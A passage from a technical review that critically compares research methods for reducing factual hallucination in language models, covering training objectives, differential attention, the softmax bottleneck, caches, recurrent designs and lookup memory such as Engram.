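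*Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a simpler way to check whether a model ignores the subject, which is to remove the less common condition from a prompt and compare the model's predictions before and after. If they barely change, the model was making little use of that condition. The paper reports that this check predicted hallucinations well across several tasks and model families. *PretrainRL* attributes its models' errors to ignored subjects but does not include such a test.

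The main example of hidden knowledge in *PretrainRL* is also unconvincing. When asked what Yungay is the capital of, the model ranked the right answer, "Yungay Province", 29th of 50, with a probability of about $5.6 \times 10^{-33}$. The paper takes this as a sign that the model remembers the fact. But the answer repeats the name in the question, so a model could easily include it among 50 guesses without knowing anything about Yungay.

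The best remedy depends on why the model gets a rare fact wrong. If it has learned the fact but gives a common answer a higher probability, lowering the probability of the common answer can help. If the model is too small to learn the fact or hasn't seen it often enough, it needs more parameters, more repetition or an outside source. The results on PopQA suggest that both causes matter. Adding DPO helped Qwen models of a fixed size, and going from 4 to 14 billion parameters with the same method raised accuracy from 37.69% to 63.44%.

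### What the two methods cost

Ordinary pre-training processes each document once and gets a training signal from every token. Tan and colleagues' method has to generate new text and run a judge on it. Their factuality run used 64 GPUs for 2,000 steps, with 256 prefixes per step. The model wrote 16 continuations for each prefix, or about a billion tokens in total. The judge made 16 factuality checks and 120 quality comparisons per prefix, or about 70 million judgements in total. The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, also writes out its reasoning before each verdict and is too large to share a machine with the model being trained.

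Using eight continuations per prefix instead of 16 cut the number of judgements from 136 to 36 and lowered the factuality average only from 57.6 to 56.9. The average was much lower with four continuations (48.8) or two (46.2). The judge can make fewer comparisons still by comparing each continuation only with the original text. With eight continuations, this lowered the factuality average slightly, to 55.7, but the rate at which the model's writing beat the base model's fell from 83.1% to 64.2%.

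Tan and colleagues also tried a smaller judge, fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model to judge coherence and safety. A model trained for quality with this judge won 72.1% of comparisons with the base model, while one trained with GPT-OSS-120B as judge won 84.3%. They did not try the smaller judge for factuality, where its limited knowledge would probably be a greater handicap.

*PretrainRL* needs much less computation. Training used eight H800 GPUs and a single pass over the repeated questions. The model's likely falsehoods have to be found only once, before training, and a sample of 1,000 questions per type gives a similar list to the full dataset. DPO adds some computation because it also processes the rejected answers and runs the frozen copy. The computation needed for larger datasets is hard to estimate because the paper gives the size of its largest one, EntityQuestions, variously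 as 1.75 million, about 175,000 and 17,000 questions.

*PretrainRL* needs less compute than a judge but has much narrower coverage, because it can train only on facts already in a database. A judge can assess a continuation of almost any document, but judging a whole corpus would take an enormous amount of compute. A corpus of a trillion tokens contains about 7.8 billion stretches of 128 tokens, which would require about a trillion judgements at 136 per stretch. A developer would have to limit judging to a small part of the corpus, ideally text that is dense with facts and reliable enough to serve as a reference.

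Neither team compared its method with ordinary training that used the same amount of compute. Tan and colleagues accept that their method is slower, but argue that it will become more attractive as developers run out of new text and further next-token training stops helping. That may be true for a large developer with spare compute. A smaller team could first try the simpler option of next-token training on text that states the right answers, which produced most of the Qwen models' improvement on PopQA.

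## Changing attention and the output layer

Some researchers trace hallucinations to the structure of the Transformer. Attention can focus on the wrong words, and the output layer can't produce certain combinations of probabilities. Changes to both parts have made models more faithful to supplied text. In the clearest result, the Differential Transformer raised the share of accurate summaries and answers from 35% to 46% in models with about 3 billion parameters. The experiments hardly test whether these changes help a model recall facts from memory.

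### Errors in remembering one bit

*Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) tested attention on a task that requires remembering a single digit. Each string alternates between instructions and digits. The instructions are w (write), i (ignore) and r (read), and after a read the model must give the digit that followed the most recent write. For example, "w 0 i 1 i 0 r" should be followed by 0, and "w 0 i 1 w 1 r" by 1. In principle, one attention head can solve the task by putting all its weight on the latest write.

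The training strings had 512 symbols, and about 80% of their instructions were "ignore" and 10% were "write". Liu and colleagues then tested the models on two kinds of string that were rare in the training data. In sparse strings, only about 1% of instructions were writes, so the latest write was often far back. In dense strings, nearly half were writes. Transformers could score perfectly on ordinary strings and still make occasional errors on both rare kinds. The number of errors varied between training runs and between points in the same run. An LSTM, an older recurrent network, made no errors in any of 100 runs, although it had trained on a twentieth as many examples. Existing language models with around 10 billion parameters also made rare errors when given the task in ordinary words, and they made more as the text grew longer.

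Liu and colleagues call these errors attention glitches. One possible cause is dilution. Softmax gives every token some weight, so many irrelevant tokens can together outweigh the relevant one. If the right token's score is 5 points above every other score in a text of $n$ tokens, its weight is

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + n - 1}$$

This weight falls from 60% with 100 tokens to 13% with 1,000. But dilution doesn't explain the errors on dense strings, where the latest write is usually close. Liu and colleagues prove that attention in a simplified one-layer model can also put nearly all its weight on the wrong position unless the parameters meet an exact condition.

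To counter dilution, they added a penalty to the loss that encourages each head to concentrate its attention. One version uses entropy:

$$H(\alpha) = -\sum_j \alpha_j \ln \alpha_j$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the weight on token $j$. The entropy is zero when one token has all the weight and highest when all tokens have equal weight. This sharpening cut errors by about a factor of ten but did not eliminate them. It makes attention more decisive, but not necessarily more accurate. In one sharpened model, a head fixed on an early write instead of the latest one. Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 Transformers in all, and found it very hard to improve results on sparse and dense strings at the same time.

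Changing the training text worked much better. Training the same network on a mixture that included sparse and dense strings produced no detected errors in 6 of 25 runs, and far fewer than before in the rest. Larger networks, longer training and more strings of the original kind helped much less. If a developer can anticipate the difficult cases, adding examples of them may be a better first step than changing attention.

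Liu and colleagues hypothesize that attention glitches cause some of the errors in which a model contradicts its input, but they did not test this. The task doesn't require recalling facts, so it provides no evidence about errors of recall such as wrong birthdays.

### Subtracting one attention map from another

*Differential Transformer* (2024) proposes a different remedy for attention that spreads over irrelevant text. Each head computes two sets of attention weights, called maps, and subtracts a multiple of the second from the first:

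$$\text{DiffAttn}(X) = \left(\text{softmax}\left(\frac{Q_1K_1^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right) - \lambda\,\text{softmax}\left(\frac{Q_2K_2^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)\right)V$$

Here $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are two sets of query vectors, $K_1$ and $K_2$ are two sets of key vectors, $V$ holds the value vectors and $d$ is the length of each query. The model learns $\lambda$, which starts at 0.2 in the first layer and close to 0.8 in the deepest ones. The design uses half as many heads to keep the number of parameters the same.

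The idea resembles noise-cancelling headphones, which remove a sound by subtracting a copy of it. Suppose that a text has one token with the answer and three distracting ones, and that $\lambda$ is 0.6. With invented weights, the calculation is:

| Token | First map | Second map | First − 0.6 × second | Share of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 85% |
| Distraction 1 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 10% |
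| Distraction 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 5% |
| Distraction 3 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0% |

The results add up to only 0.40, so a normalisation step then rescales the head's output. The subtraction helps only if the second map concentrates on the distractions. If the two maps were identical, the answer's share would stay at 40%. The second map has no separate training signal, so the model has to learn what to subtract using only the next-token loss.

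The Differential Transformer does seem to learn to focus on relevant text. In one test, the model had to find a number hidden in a long text. When the number was at the end, a standard Transformer put 9% of its attention on the answer and 49% on irrelevant text, while the Differential Transformer put 40% on the answer and 1% on irrelevant text. When the text contained six hidden numbers and the question asked for two of them, the standard Transformer's accuracy was 55% and the Differential Transformer's was 85%.

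The hallucination test compared two base models of about the same size, trained with the same settings on 350 billion tokens. They summarised documents or answered questions about them. GPT-4o, acting as the judge model, compared each output with a reference answer and decided whether it was accurate and free of hallucinations. The shares that passed were:

| Dataset | Task | Transformer | Differential Transformer |
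|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | Summarising news | 44% | 53% |
| CNN/DM | Summarising news | 32% | 41% |
| MultiNews | Summarising several articles | 42% | 61% |
| Qasper | Questions about one document | 28% | 39% |
| HotpotQA | Questions about several documents | 36% | 46% |
| 2WikiMQA | Questions about several documents | 29% | 36% |

Each figure comes from only 100 examples, so a gap of up to about 14 points on a single dataset could be due to chance. Only the gap on MultiNews is larger. But the new model did better on all six datasets, and across the 600 examples together, the share of outputs that passed rises from 35.2% to 46.0%, which is too large a difference to be explained by the choice of examples. This is close to a matched comparison and is good evidence that the new attention reduces contradictions of supplied text, though more than half of the new model's outputs still failed.

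The test didn't measure how well the models recall facts from memory, because the documents contained the information needed. In a separate comparison of models with 1.4 billion parameters, the next-token loss fell from 0.898 to 0.880 on tokens that the model could copy from earlier in the text, and from 3.272 to 3.247 on the others. The benefit therefore isn't limited to copying, but a lower loss doesn't show that a model makes fewer false statements.

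### Later versions of differential attention

Later work supports some of the claims about training efficiency but hasn't repeated the hallucination test. *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions* (2025) trained its own version because the original model's parameters weren't public, and found that it needed noticeably more computation and memory than a standard Transformer with the same number of parameters. *Shared DIFF Transformer* (Cang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that computing the two attention maps independently wastes parameters and makes the subtraction unstable. It derives both maps from a shared set of parameters and reports better retrieval from long texts than the original.

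The video model paper *Summer-22B* (2026) found differential attention promising in small models but unstable in models with billions of parameters, and returned to ordinary attention without investigating the cause. *Differential Transformer V2* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) identifies the normalisation after the subtraction as a likely cause. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 8,192 tokens, the values largely cancel out, and normalisation then multiplies the small remainder by about 90. In long training runs, this led to very large adjustments to the parameters.

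The original design needed this step, because without it the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model rose from 3.062 to 3.122, above that of a standard Transformer. Version 2 makes the step unnecessary by calculating a separate $\lambda$ for each token and head, keeping it between 0 and 1, and doubling the number of queries instead of halving the number of heads. After a trillion tokens of training, its loss was 0.02 to 0.03 lower than a standard Transformer's. Ye and colleagues had not yet tested it on long texts, and they reported no hallucination results.

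*Grouped Differential Attention* (2025), from the Korean developer Motif Technologies, gives most heads to the first map and lets several of them share one head for the second. In models with 0.9 billion parameters, a 3:1 ratio raised the average on seven general benchmarks by 0.9% relative to an even split, while an 11:1 ratio lowered it by 2.0%. Both changes are small, and none of the benchmarks measures hallucination.

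Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026), with 314 billion parameters and about 12.5 trillion training tokens, is the largest test of differential attention so far. In a controlled experiment on smaller models of about 10 billion parameters, grouped differential attention needed 9.2% fewer tokens to reach the same loss as a comparable design without subtraction. The finished model answered 30.1% of AA-Omniscience questions correctly. Its non-hallucination score of 71.6 was one of the higher scores in the company's comparison.

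That score can't be credited to attention. During post-training, Motif Technologies trained a separate model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 1/3 for abstaining and 0 for an error, then transferred this behaviour to Motif 3. In the same comparison, Qwen-3.7 Max scored slightly higher on both accuracy and non-hallucination. To isolate the effect of attention, the company would have to give a model with ordinary attention the same post-training.

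### The softmax bottleneck

Even if attention finds the right words, the output layer may be unable to give them the right probabilities. As described earlier, this layer scores each word $v$ by multiplying the final vector $h$ with a stored vector $w_v$. Related words often have vectors that form a parallelogram. The difference between "king" and "man", for example, is roughly the same as the difference between "queen" and "woman". If the match is exact, then

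$$w_{\text{king}} + w_{\text{woman}} = w_{\text{queen}} + w_{\text{man}}$$

Now take a story in which a jester debates whether to bow to the woman or the king, and then decides to bow to one of them. The next word should be "king" or "woman", with about equal probability. But multiplying both sides of the equation by $h$ gives

$$h \cdot w_{\text{king}} + h \cdot w_{\text{woman}} = h \cdot w_{\text{queen}} + h \cdot w_{\text{man}}$$

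If "king" and "woman" both scored higher than both "queen" and "man", the left side would be larger than the right side. Therefore, no vector $h$ can rank the two correct words above the two wrong ones.

An example with two-number vectors shows the problem. The first number stands for royalty and the second for being female, so "man" is (0, 0), "woman" is (0, 1), "king" is (1, 0) and "queen" is (1, 1). With $h = (2, 2)$, "king" and "woman" both score 2, but "queen" scores 4. If the vocabulary had only these four words, "queen" would get 78% of the probability.

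Softmax turns equal sums of scores into equal products of probabilities, so

$$p(\text{king})\,p(\text{woman}) = p(\text{queen})\,p(\text{man})$$

The model's lowest possible average loss is then 1.386, which it reaches by giving each word a probability of 0.25. Without the restriction, it could reach 0.693 by giving each right word a probability of 0.5. Half the time, then, the best model under this restriction would have the jester bow to someone who isn't in the story. Better attention can't solve this, because attention only changes $h$, and the argument holds for every $h$.

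This is one case of a general limit called the softmax bottleneck. *HISTALIGN* (Wan, Zhang and Bansal, 2023) explains it with a table of log probabilities that has a row for every context and a column for every word in the vocabulary. Natural language may need as many independent patterns in this table as there are words, but a standard output layer can produce only about as many as there are numbers in $h$. Large models have a longer $h$, which eases the problem.

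The bottleneck matters when several words should be likely at once. A model can still give a single right answer the highest score, as $h = (2, -2)$ does for "king". Most factual questions have one right answer, so the bottleneck is probably a minor cause of errors in recalling facts.

### Extra output vectors, pointers and caches

The most direct remedy is to give the model several output vectors, so that one can favour "king" and another "woman". A mixture of softmaxes does this by scoring the whole vocabulary with each vector and combining the results, which makes generation slower. Chang, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks*, found a cheaper way. Their context partition uses one vector for words that have already appeared in the text and another for all other words:

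$$\text{score}(x) = \begin{cases} f_S \cdot w_x & \text{if } x \text{ is in the text} \\ f_V \cdot w_x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the jester example, $f_S$ could be (4, 4) and $f_V$ could be (−2, −2), which would give "king" and "woman" just under 50% each. When the likely words, such as the surnames of famous actors called Ryan, aren't in the text, a further vector can rescore the words the model initially ranked highest.

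A pointer network also treats words from the text separately, but it replaces their stored vectors with new ones calculated from the passage. "King" and "woman" can then have similar vectors in this story even if they don't elsewhere. Chang and colleagues found that the simpler context partition worked about as well, even though it can't use attention to find and copy words. This suggests that most of the benefit of pointer networks comes from avoiding the bottleneck, although researchers had usually credited the copying.

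Chang and colleagues continued training GPT-2 with a combination of these methods and compared it with a version that kept the ordinary output layer. The new version was 21% more likely to copy names from the prompt, but only 9% more likely to produce the names in the real continuation, so some of the extra copying was unhelpful. The combined method also made the small GPT-2 about 45% slower and the medium one about 20% slower, though they expect better software to reduce the slowdown.

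For summarisation, they fine-tuned T5 and BART, two families that read the whole source before writing. They measured accuracy with FactCC, an automatic score for whether a summary is consistent with its source. Compared with the ordinary output layer, the combined method changed the score by the following number of points out of 100:

| Model | CNN/DM | XSum | BookSum (stories) | SAMSum (dialogues) | Average |
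|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Small | +1.9 | +1.9 | +1.6 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| T5-Base | +0.9 | +1.1 | +0.8 | −0.1 | +0.7 |
| BART-Base | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.6 | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| BART-Large | +0.5 | −1.5 | +0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The gains are small and disappear in BART-Large. Chang and colleagues note that their methods help smaller models more, probably because shorter vectors make it more likely that a wrong word lies between the right ones. They also tested GPT-3.5, whose output vector has about 12,000 numbers, on similar examples. It gave "woman" a probability of about 67%, favouring it over "king", and gave "queen" only a small probability. Some of the bottleneck therefore remained, but it skewed the choice between right answers more than it produced a wrong one. They didn't have people check the summaries, and they warn that a summary can become more accurate just by copying more of its source.

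HistAlign, Wan and colleagues' method, instead adds a local cache, which is a list of earlier tokens, each stored with the vector the model had computed just before that token. When the model predicts the next word, it compares its current vector $h_t$ with the stored ones. The probability of a word $w$ is proportional to

$$\exp(h_t \cdot e_w) + \sum_{i:\,x_i = w} \exp(\text{sim}(h_t, h_i))$$

where $e_w$ is the word's stored output vector, $x_i$ is an earlier token, $h_i$ is the vector stored with it and sim measures similarity. With the earlier vector (2, 2), suppose that the cache contains one match each for "king" and "woman", both with a similarity of 5. Their probabilities rise from 10% to 42% each, and that of "queen" falls from 78% to 15%.

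This works only if the current vector is most similar to the relevant entries. Wan and colleagues found that existing caches often favoured irrelevant words, such as "to" and "jester" in the story. They therefore added a second loss in fine-tuning that trains the model to give the highest similarity to earlier occurrences of the right word, lower similarity to words with related meanings, and the lowest to unrelated words. In summarisation, the cache holds tokens from the source document instead of the summary.

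Wan and colleagues report that HistAlign made BART-Large's news summaries and table descriptions more faithful. This is encouraging because Chang and colleagues' method gave no consistent improvement in the same model. But BART-Large is small by current standards, and both teams fine-tuned existing models instead of pre-training new ones. A local cache also contains only words from the current text, so it can't supply a missing fact, though a large memory table inside the network might.

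### Recurrent, hybrid and attention-based models

A developer could also replace some or all of the attention layers. Recurrent models read text one token at a time and update a summary of fixed size, called the state. In its simplest form, the update is

$$h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t$$

where $x_t$ is the new token's vector, $h_t$ is the state, and $A$ and $B$ hold learned parameters. Attention keeps separate information about every earlier token, but a recurrent model has to fit everything into the state. Hybrid models combine the two kinds of layer. The LSTM's perfect results on the flip-flop task don't settle which is better, because one bit easily fits in the state and a long document may not.

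Huang, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2024), in *Do Robot Snakes Dream like Electric Sheep?*, compared existing models of all three kinds, from under 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They used 20 tasks in six groups: answering questions from memory, summarisation, reading comprehension, following instructions, detecting hallucinations and checking facts. Overall, no design hallucinated consistently more than the others, but two tests showed large differences. One was PopQA, and the other was MemoTrap, which asks for an unusual ending to a well-known proverb. Higher scores are better on both:

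| Attention-based model | Recurrent or hybrid model | PopQA, attention | PopQA, recurrent or hybrid | MemoTrap, attention | MemoTrap, recurrent or hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | FalconMamba (recurrent) | 17.5 | 0.7 | 38.9 | 58.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | RecurrentGemma 2B (hybrid) | 13.6 | 7.6 | 42.7 | 53.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | RecurrentGemma 9B (hybrid) | 18.2 | 16.0 | 34.4 | 43.4 |
| Mixtral | Jamba (hybrid) | 31.9 | 0.4 | – | – |

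Huang, Parthasarathi and colleagues conclude that recurrent and hybrid models are worse at recalling rare facts but better at following the text in their context. They suggest that these models memorise less and so rely more on that text.

The evidence on rare facts is weaker than the table suggests, because the models in each pair differ in training as well as design. The scores of 0.7 and 0.4 are also suspiciously low. Scoring required an exact match with an accepted answer, so a model that knew the fact but added a few words would fail. RecurrentGemma 2B, one of the smallest models in the table, scored far higher than Jamba, so the low scores are more likely due to answer format than to an almost complete lack of knowledge. The two 9-billion-parameter models differ by only 2.2 points. Zucchet and colleagues also found that a recurrent network learned facts in the same three phases as a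 Transformer.

The MemoTrap result is more consistent, with gaps of 9 to 20 points in all three pairs. It could reflect closer attention to the instructions or weaker memory, since a model that hasn't learned a proverb well is less likely to complete it in the usual way. Gemma 2's score fell as the model grew, which fits the second explanation. When Shi and colleagues placed related documents together in training, the MemoTrap score likewise improved but answers from memory did not. The differences were not clear in Mamba, Finch and Pythia, which were trained on about 300 billion tokens, compared with more than a trillion for the others.

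Across the wider set of tasks, factual accuracy depended on model size regardless of architecture. Small recurrent and hybrid models were often more faithful to supplied text than small attention-based models, but greater size and instruction tuning improved their faithfulness much less. A small recurrent base model's lead may therefore shrink when developers scale it up or turn it into an assistant.

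## Adding lookup memory inside the network

A network can contain a large lookup table that it fills during pre-training, instead of a cache of the current text. Each token reads only a few rows, so developers can make the table very large without adding much computation. Meta added such a table to a small model and nearly doubled its score on TriviaQA. DeepSeek ran a stricter comparison that also held the total number of parameters fixed, and found a gain of about two points. Both teams measured correct answers, but neither reported how often its models abstained.

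### Finding rows by similarity

In an ordinary Transformer, every token passes through all the parameters of each feed-forward network, so doubling the parameters roughly doubles the computation. A fact such as a celebrity's birthday needs storage more than computation. *Memory Layers at Scale* (Berges, Oğuz and colleagues, 2024) therefore replaced some of the feed-forward networks with memory layers.

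Each row of the table has a key and a value, and the model learns both in training. The layer turns a token's vector into a query $q$, finds the $k$ rows whose keys match it best, and adds up their values:

$$y = \sum_{i \in I} s_i v_i \qquad s = \text{softmax}(K_I\, q)$$

Here $I$ is the set of chosen rows, $K_I$ holds their keys and $v_i$ is the value in row $i$. Attention works similarly, but it computes its keys and values from the current text, while a memory layer stores them as parameters.

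Comparing a query with millions of keys would be slow. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) introduced a shortcut that stores two lists of half-keys and treats every pair with one half-key from each list as a full key. Two lists of 1,024 half-keys therefore cover 1,048,576 rows. The layer splits the query in half, scores each half against its own list, and adds the two scores to get each row's score.

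Suppose each list has three half-keys, with scores of 5, 2 and 1 on one list and 4, 3 and 0 on the other. To find the best two of the nine rows, the layer keeps the top two half-keys from each list and compares only the four sums 9, 8, 6 and 5. It selects the rows with 9 and 8, and softmax gives them weights of 73% and 27%. This shortcut always finds the best $k$ rows, because if a row uses a half-key outside the top $k$ on its list, swapping in any of those $k$ gives a row with a higher score.

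Berges and colleagues let several layers share one table. On TriviaQA, the loss on the right answer was 8.34 with one memory layer and 7.20 with three widely spaced ones, but rose to 7.73 with six. Each memory layer replaces a feed-forward network, so a model with too many memory layers loses computation it needs.

Their main baseline was a mixture of experts, a common design in which a layer contains several feed-forward networks, called experts, and each token uses only some of them. This also adds parameters without adding much computation. They trained the following models on a trillion tokens each, except for Llama 2 7B, an existing model that had twice as many tokens and ten times the computation:

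| Model | Total parameters | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Transformer | 1.3 billion | 7.8 | 32.6 |
| Mixture of experts | 3.5 billion | 8.1 | 31.5 |
| Memory with 1 million rows | 3.4 billion | 13.7 | 42.9 |
| Memory with 64 million rows | 139 billion | 20.8 | 62.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 25.1 | 64.0 |

The memory model with a million rows clearly beat the mixture of experts of about the same size. But the mixture of experts looks like a weak baseline, because it scored lower on TriviaQA than the ordinary Transformer despite having more than twice as many parameters. This may be because it assigned tokens to experts by different rules in training and testing. The score of 62.1 came from a table with about a hundred times as many parameters as the original model, and there was no mixture of experts of that size for comparison.

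The gain was smaller in a larger model. Adding 64 billion memory parameters to an 8-billion-parameter model raised its TriviaQA score from 51.7 to 57.6 after 200 billion training tokens, and from 63.6 to 68.2 after a trillion. The gain therefore shrank from 5.9 points to 4.6 as training continued. Berges and colleagues think memory helps a model learn facts faster. If so, part of the benefit may disappear in the much longer training runs that developers now use.

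### Finding rows by phrase

Engram, DeepSeek's version, uses the words themselves to find a row in a table. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* that a Transformer wastes several layers piecing together familiar names. In an example they take from earlier research, a model processing "Diana, Princess of Wales" at first represents "Wales" as a country and doesn't identify Diana until the sixth layer. The table could supply the information about her much earlier.

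At the last word of "Alexander the Great", Engram works as follows:

1. It normalises the tokens. "Great" and "great" may have different numbers in the vocabulary, so Engram gives one number to all tokens that differ only in capitals or similar details. This shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23%.
2. It takes the last two tokens and the last three, which here are "the great" and "alexander the great".
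3. It puts each sequence through eight hash functions. A hash function is a fixed formula that scrambles the token numbers into a row number. Each function has its own table, so the two sequences together select 16 rows.
4. It joins the 16 rows into one vector, $e$, and uses a gate to decide how much of this vector to pass on.

No table could have a row for every possible phrase, so some phrases have to share rows. Using eight functions makes it unlikely that two phrases share all their rows. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 16 rows total only about 5 kilobytes for each token and Engram layer.

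### What the gate does when memory and context disagree

The same phrase always selects the same rows, whatever the rest of the text is about. The rows for "Princess of Wales" might carry information about Diana, for example, which would be misleading in an article about Catherine. The gate lets the model reduce the influence of such rows. It multiplies $e$ by two learned matrices to get a key, $k = W_K e$, and a value, $v = W_V e$. It then compares the key with the token's current vector, $h$, which already contains information from earlier in the text:

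$$\alpha = \sigma\left(\frac{\text{norm}(h) \cdot \text{norm}(k)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

The layer passes on $\alpha v$. Here $d$ is the length of $h$, $\sigma$ is the function from the DPO loss, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and norm rescales a vector so that the squares of its entries average one. If we ignore the learned scaling inside norm, the gate depends only on $\sqrt{d}$ and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. In the models with 27 billion parameters, $d$ is 2,560, which gives these values:

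| Cosine between context and memory | Gate |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 0.02 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| −0.02 | 0.27 |
| −0.10 | 0.01 |

The gate moves towards zero when the memory contradicts the context, and even a small disagreement is enough to bring it close to zero. Unrelated memory still passes through at half strength unless the model learns to push its key away from the context. The gate scales the whole value at once, so it can't keep one fact from a row and discard another.

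"Contradict" here means that two vectors point in opposite directions. The gate cannot check whether the stored information is true. If the training text often repeats a misconception, the table can store it, and the gate can open because the misconception fits the context well.

Engram then mixes in the gated values from a few earlier positions and adds the result to the token's vector. In tests on a smaller model, removing the gate and leaving the tokens unnormalised were among the changes that increased the loss most. A single Engram module worked best in the second layer, because one round of attention has by then given the gate some context, but the model has not yet spent many layers assembling the phrase itself.

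### Dividing spare parameters between experts and memory

A developer who adds memory to a mixture of experts usually has to remove some experts to make room for it. Cheng and colleagues looked for the best way to divide the spare parameters (those a given token doesn't use) between experts and memory. They trained models of two sizes, 5.7 and 9.9 billion parameters, and kept the parameter count and the computation per token fixed at each size.

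The loss was lowest when memory received 20% to 25% of the spare parameters. With more memory than that, the model had too few experts left for work that depends on context. At the larger size, the loss fell from 1.7248 with experts alone to 1.7109 with the best split. Giving about 60% to memory led to roughly the same loss as giving it none.

These proportions minimise the average loss on ordinary text. A developer who cared mainly about rare facts might prefer a larger share for memory, but the experiment didn't measure recall at each proportion.

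### The matched comparison

Cheng and colleagues then trained two models with 26.7 billion parameters each, 3.8 billion of them active per token. One was a plain mixture of experts, and the other had 55 selectable experts per layer instead of 72, which freed 5.7 billion parameters for Engram memory. They trained both on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order. A third model had a larger memory and 39.5 billion total parameters, so it is not a matched comparison with the other two.

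| Test | Experts only, 27B | With Engram, 27B | With Engram, 40B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 70.1 | 73.8 | 76.4 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 55.7 | 59.0 | 60.7 |

This is the best-controlled evidence on lookup memory, and it gives little support to the idea that such memory improves recall of rare facts. The gain on PopQA was about 30 questions out of 14,000, too small to distinguish from chance. Only the model with 48% more parameters improved by two points. Moving parameters from experts to a table made little difference to recall of rare facts, but adding parameters helped, as Guo and Li's theory of limited storage would predict.

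Reasoning improved more than recall, perhaps because the table does some of the early layers' work. The vectors in the Engram model's fifth layer were most similar to those in about the twelfth layer of the plain model, which suggests that the Engram model had more layers left for other tasks.

Engram also made the model better at using long texts. Cheng and colleagues compared the plain model with an earlier version of the Engram model that had the same pre-training loss. After the same further training on long texts, the plain model found several hidden items with 84.2% accuracy, and the Engram model did so with 97.0% accuracy. This improvement could make a model less likely to contradict the text it is given, but the comparison did not test for hallucination in summaries or answers.

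### Switching the memory off

To find out what the table stores, Cheng and colleagues blocked its output in the finished 27-billion-parameter model. On factual tests, the model kept only 29% (on TriviaQA) to 44% of its original scores. On reading comprehension, where the passage contains the answer, it kept 81% to 93%.

They conclude that the table is the model's main store of facts. That is a reasonable description of this model, but blocking the table doesn't measure how much having one helps. With the table blocked, the model kept 29% of its TriviaQA score of 50.7, or about 15. The plain model, which was trained without a table, scored 48.8, so it evidently stores most of the same facts in its experts. Blocking the table may also have lowered the scores further because the other layers were never trained to work without it.

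### Engram in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash

DeepSeek brought a much larger Engram into service in September 2026. According to the developer's report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the model has 552 billion ordinary parameters and 196 billion in two Engram modules, which look up sequences of two, three and four tokens. The report compares its base model with two predecessors that did not have Engram:

| Base model | Total parameters | SimpleQA Verified |
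|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 30.1 |
| V4.1-Flash | 748 billion, including memory | 42.3 |
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 55.2 |

The rise from 30.1 to 42.3 can't be credited to Engram. Apart from the memory, V4.1-Flash has almost twice as many parameters as V4-Flash. DeepSeek also changed the training data, the attention and the method for adjusting parameters, and added images from the start of pre-training. The scores rise with total size, and the largest model, which has no lookup memory, did best. To isolate Engram's effect, DeepSeek would need a version of V4.1-Flash trained in the same way but with the memory parameters given to experts instead.

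In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) set every row of this memory to zero to study what it does. Accuracy fell from 52.4% to 15.6% on PopQA, but only from 82.8% to 68.4% on TriviaQA. The rest of the network apparently stores many of the well-known facts in TriviaQA but relies on the table for obscure ones. The same change lowered PopQA accuracy from 39.6% to 26.7% in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, another developer's model with a similar table.

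Without its memory, V4.1-Flash still gave well-formed but factually wrong answers instead of abstaining. However, each prompt included 15 solved examples, which encouraged the model to answer.

Compressing the table damages it less but has a similar effect. Developers have a reason to compress it, because it takes up 203 gigabytes, 40% of the model. When Chen and colleagues stored each number in about one bit instead of eight, accuracy on TriviaQA did not fall, but accuracy on PopQA fell by 3.9 points. A developer who checked only TriviaQA would therefore miss the new errors. The PopQA loss was 6.2 points for the least popular quarter of subjects and 1.5 for the most popular quarter. Asked who wrote *The Pianoplayers*, the original model correctly named Anthony Burgess, but the compressed one named Ellen Gilchrist.

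The errors arise because the gate opens widest for rare names, so damage to their rows affects the output most. Chen and colleagues used this to compress the table with less harm to accuracy, reading extra bits only where the gate and the stored values made precision matter most. At an average of 2.1 bits per number, accuracy on PopQA was within 0.2 points of that with the uncompressed table.

Besides compression, developers can save space on the graphics processors by keeping Engram's table in a server's ordinary memory. The row numbers depend only on the text, so software can fetch the rows before the model needs them. In Cheng and colleagues' test, storing a table of 100 billion parameters this way slowed generation by at most 2.8%. For a developer with plenty of cheap memory, this may be a stronger argument for Engram than the matched gains in recall.

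### Lamini's memory experts

*Banishing LLM Hallucinations Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Li, Consul and colleagues, 2024), from the company Lamini, makes a much bolder claim about memory by presenting Lamini-1 as a first model "for removing hallucinations". Lamini-1 adds about a million "memory experts", which are small sets of weights, to an existing Transformer whose own parameters stay fixed. For each question, the model selects a few experts, such as 32. Training first teaches the model which experts to select, then fixes that choice and adjusts the selected experts until the loss on the answer is close to zero.

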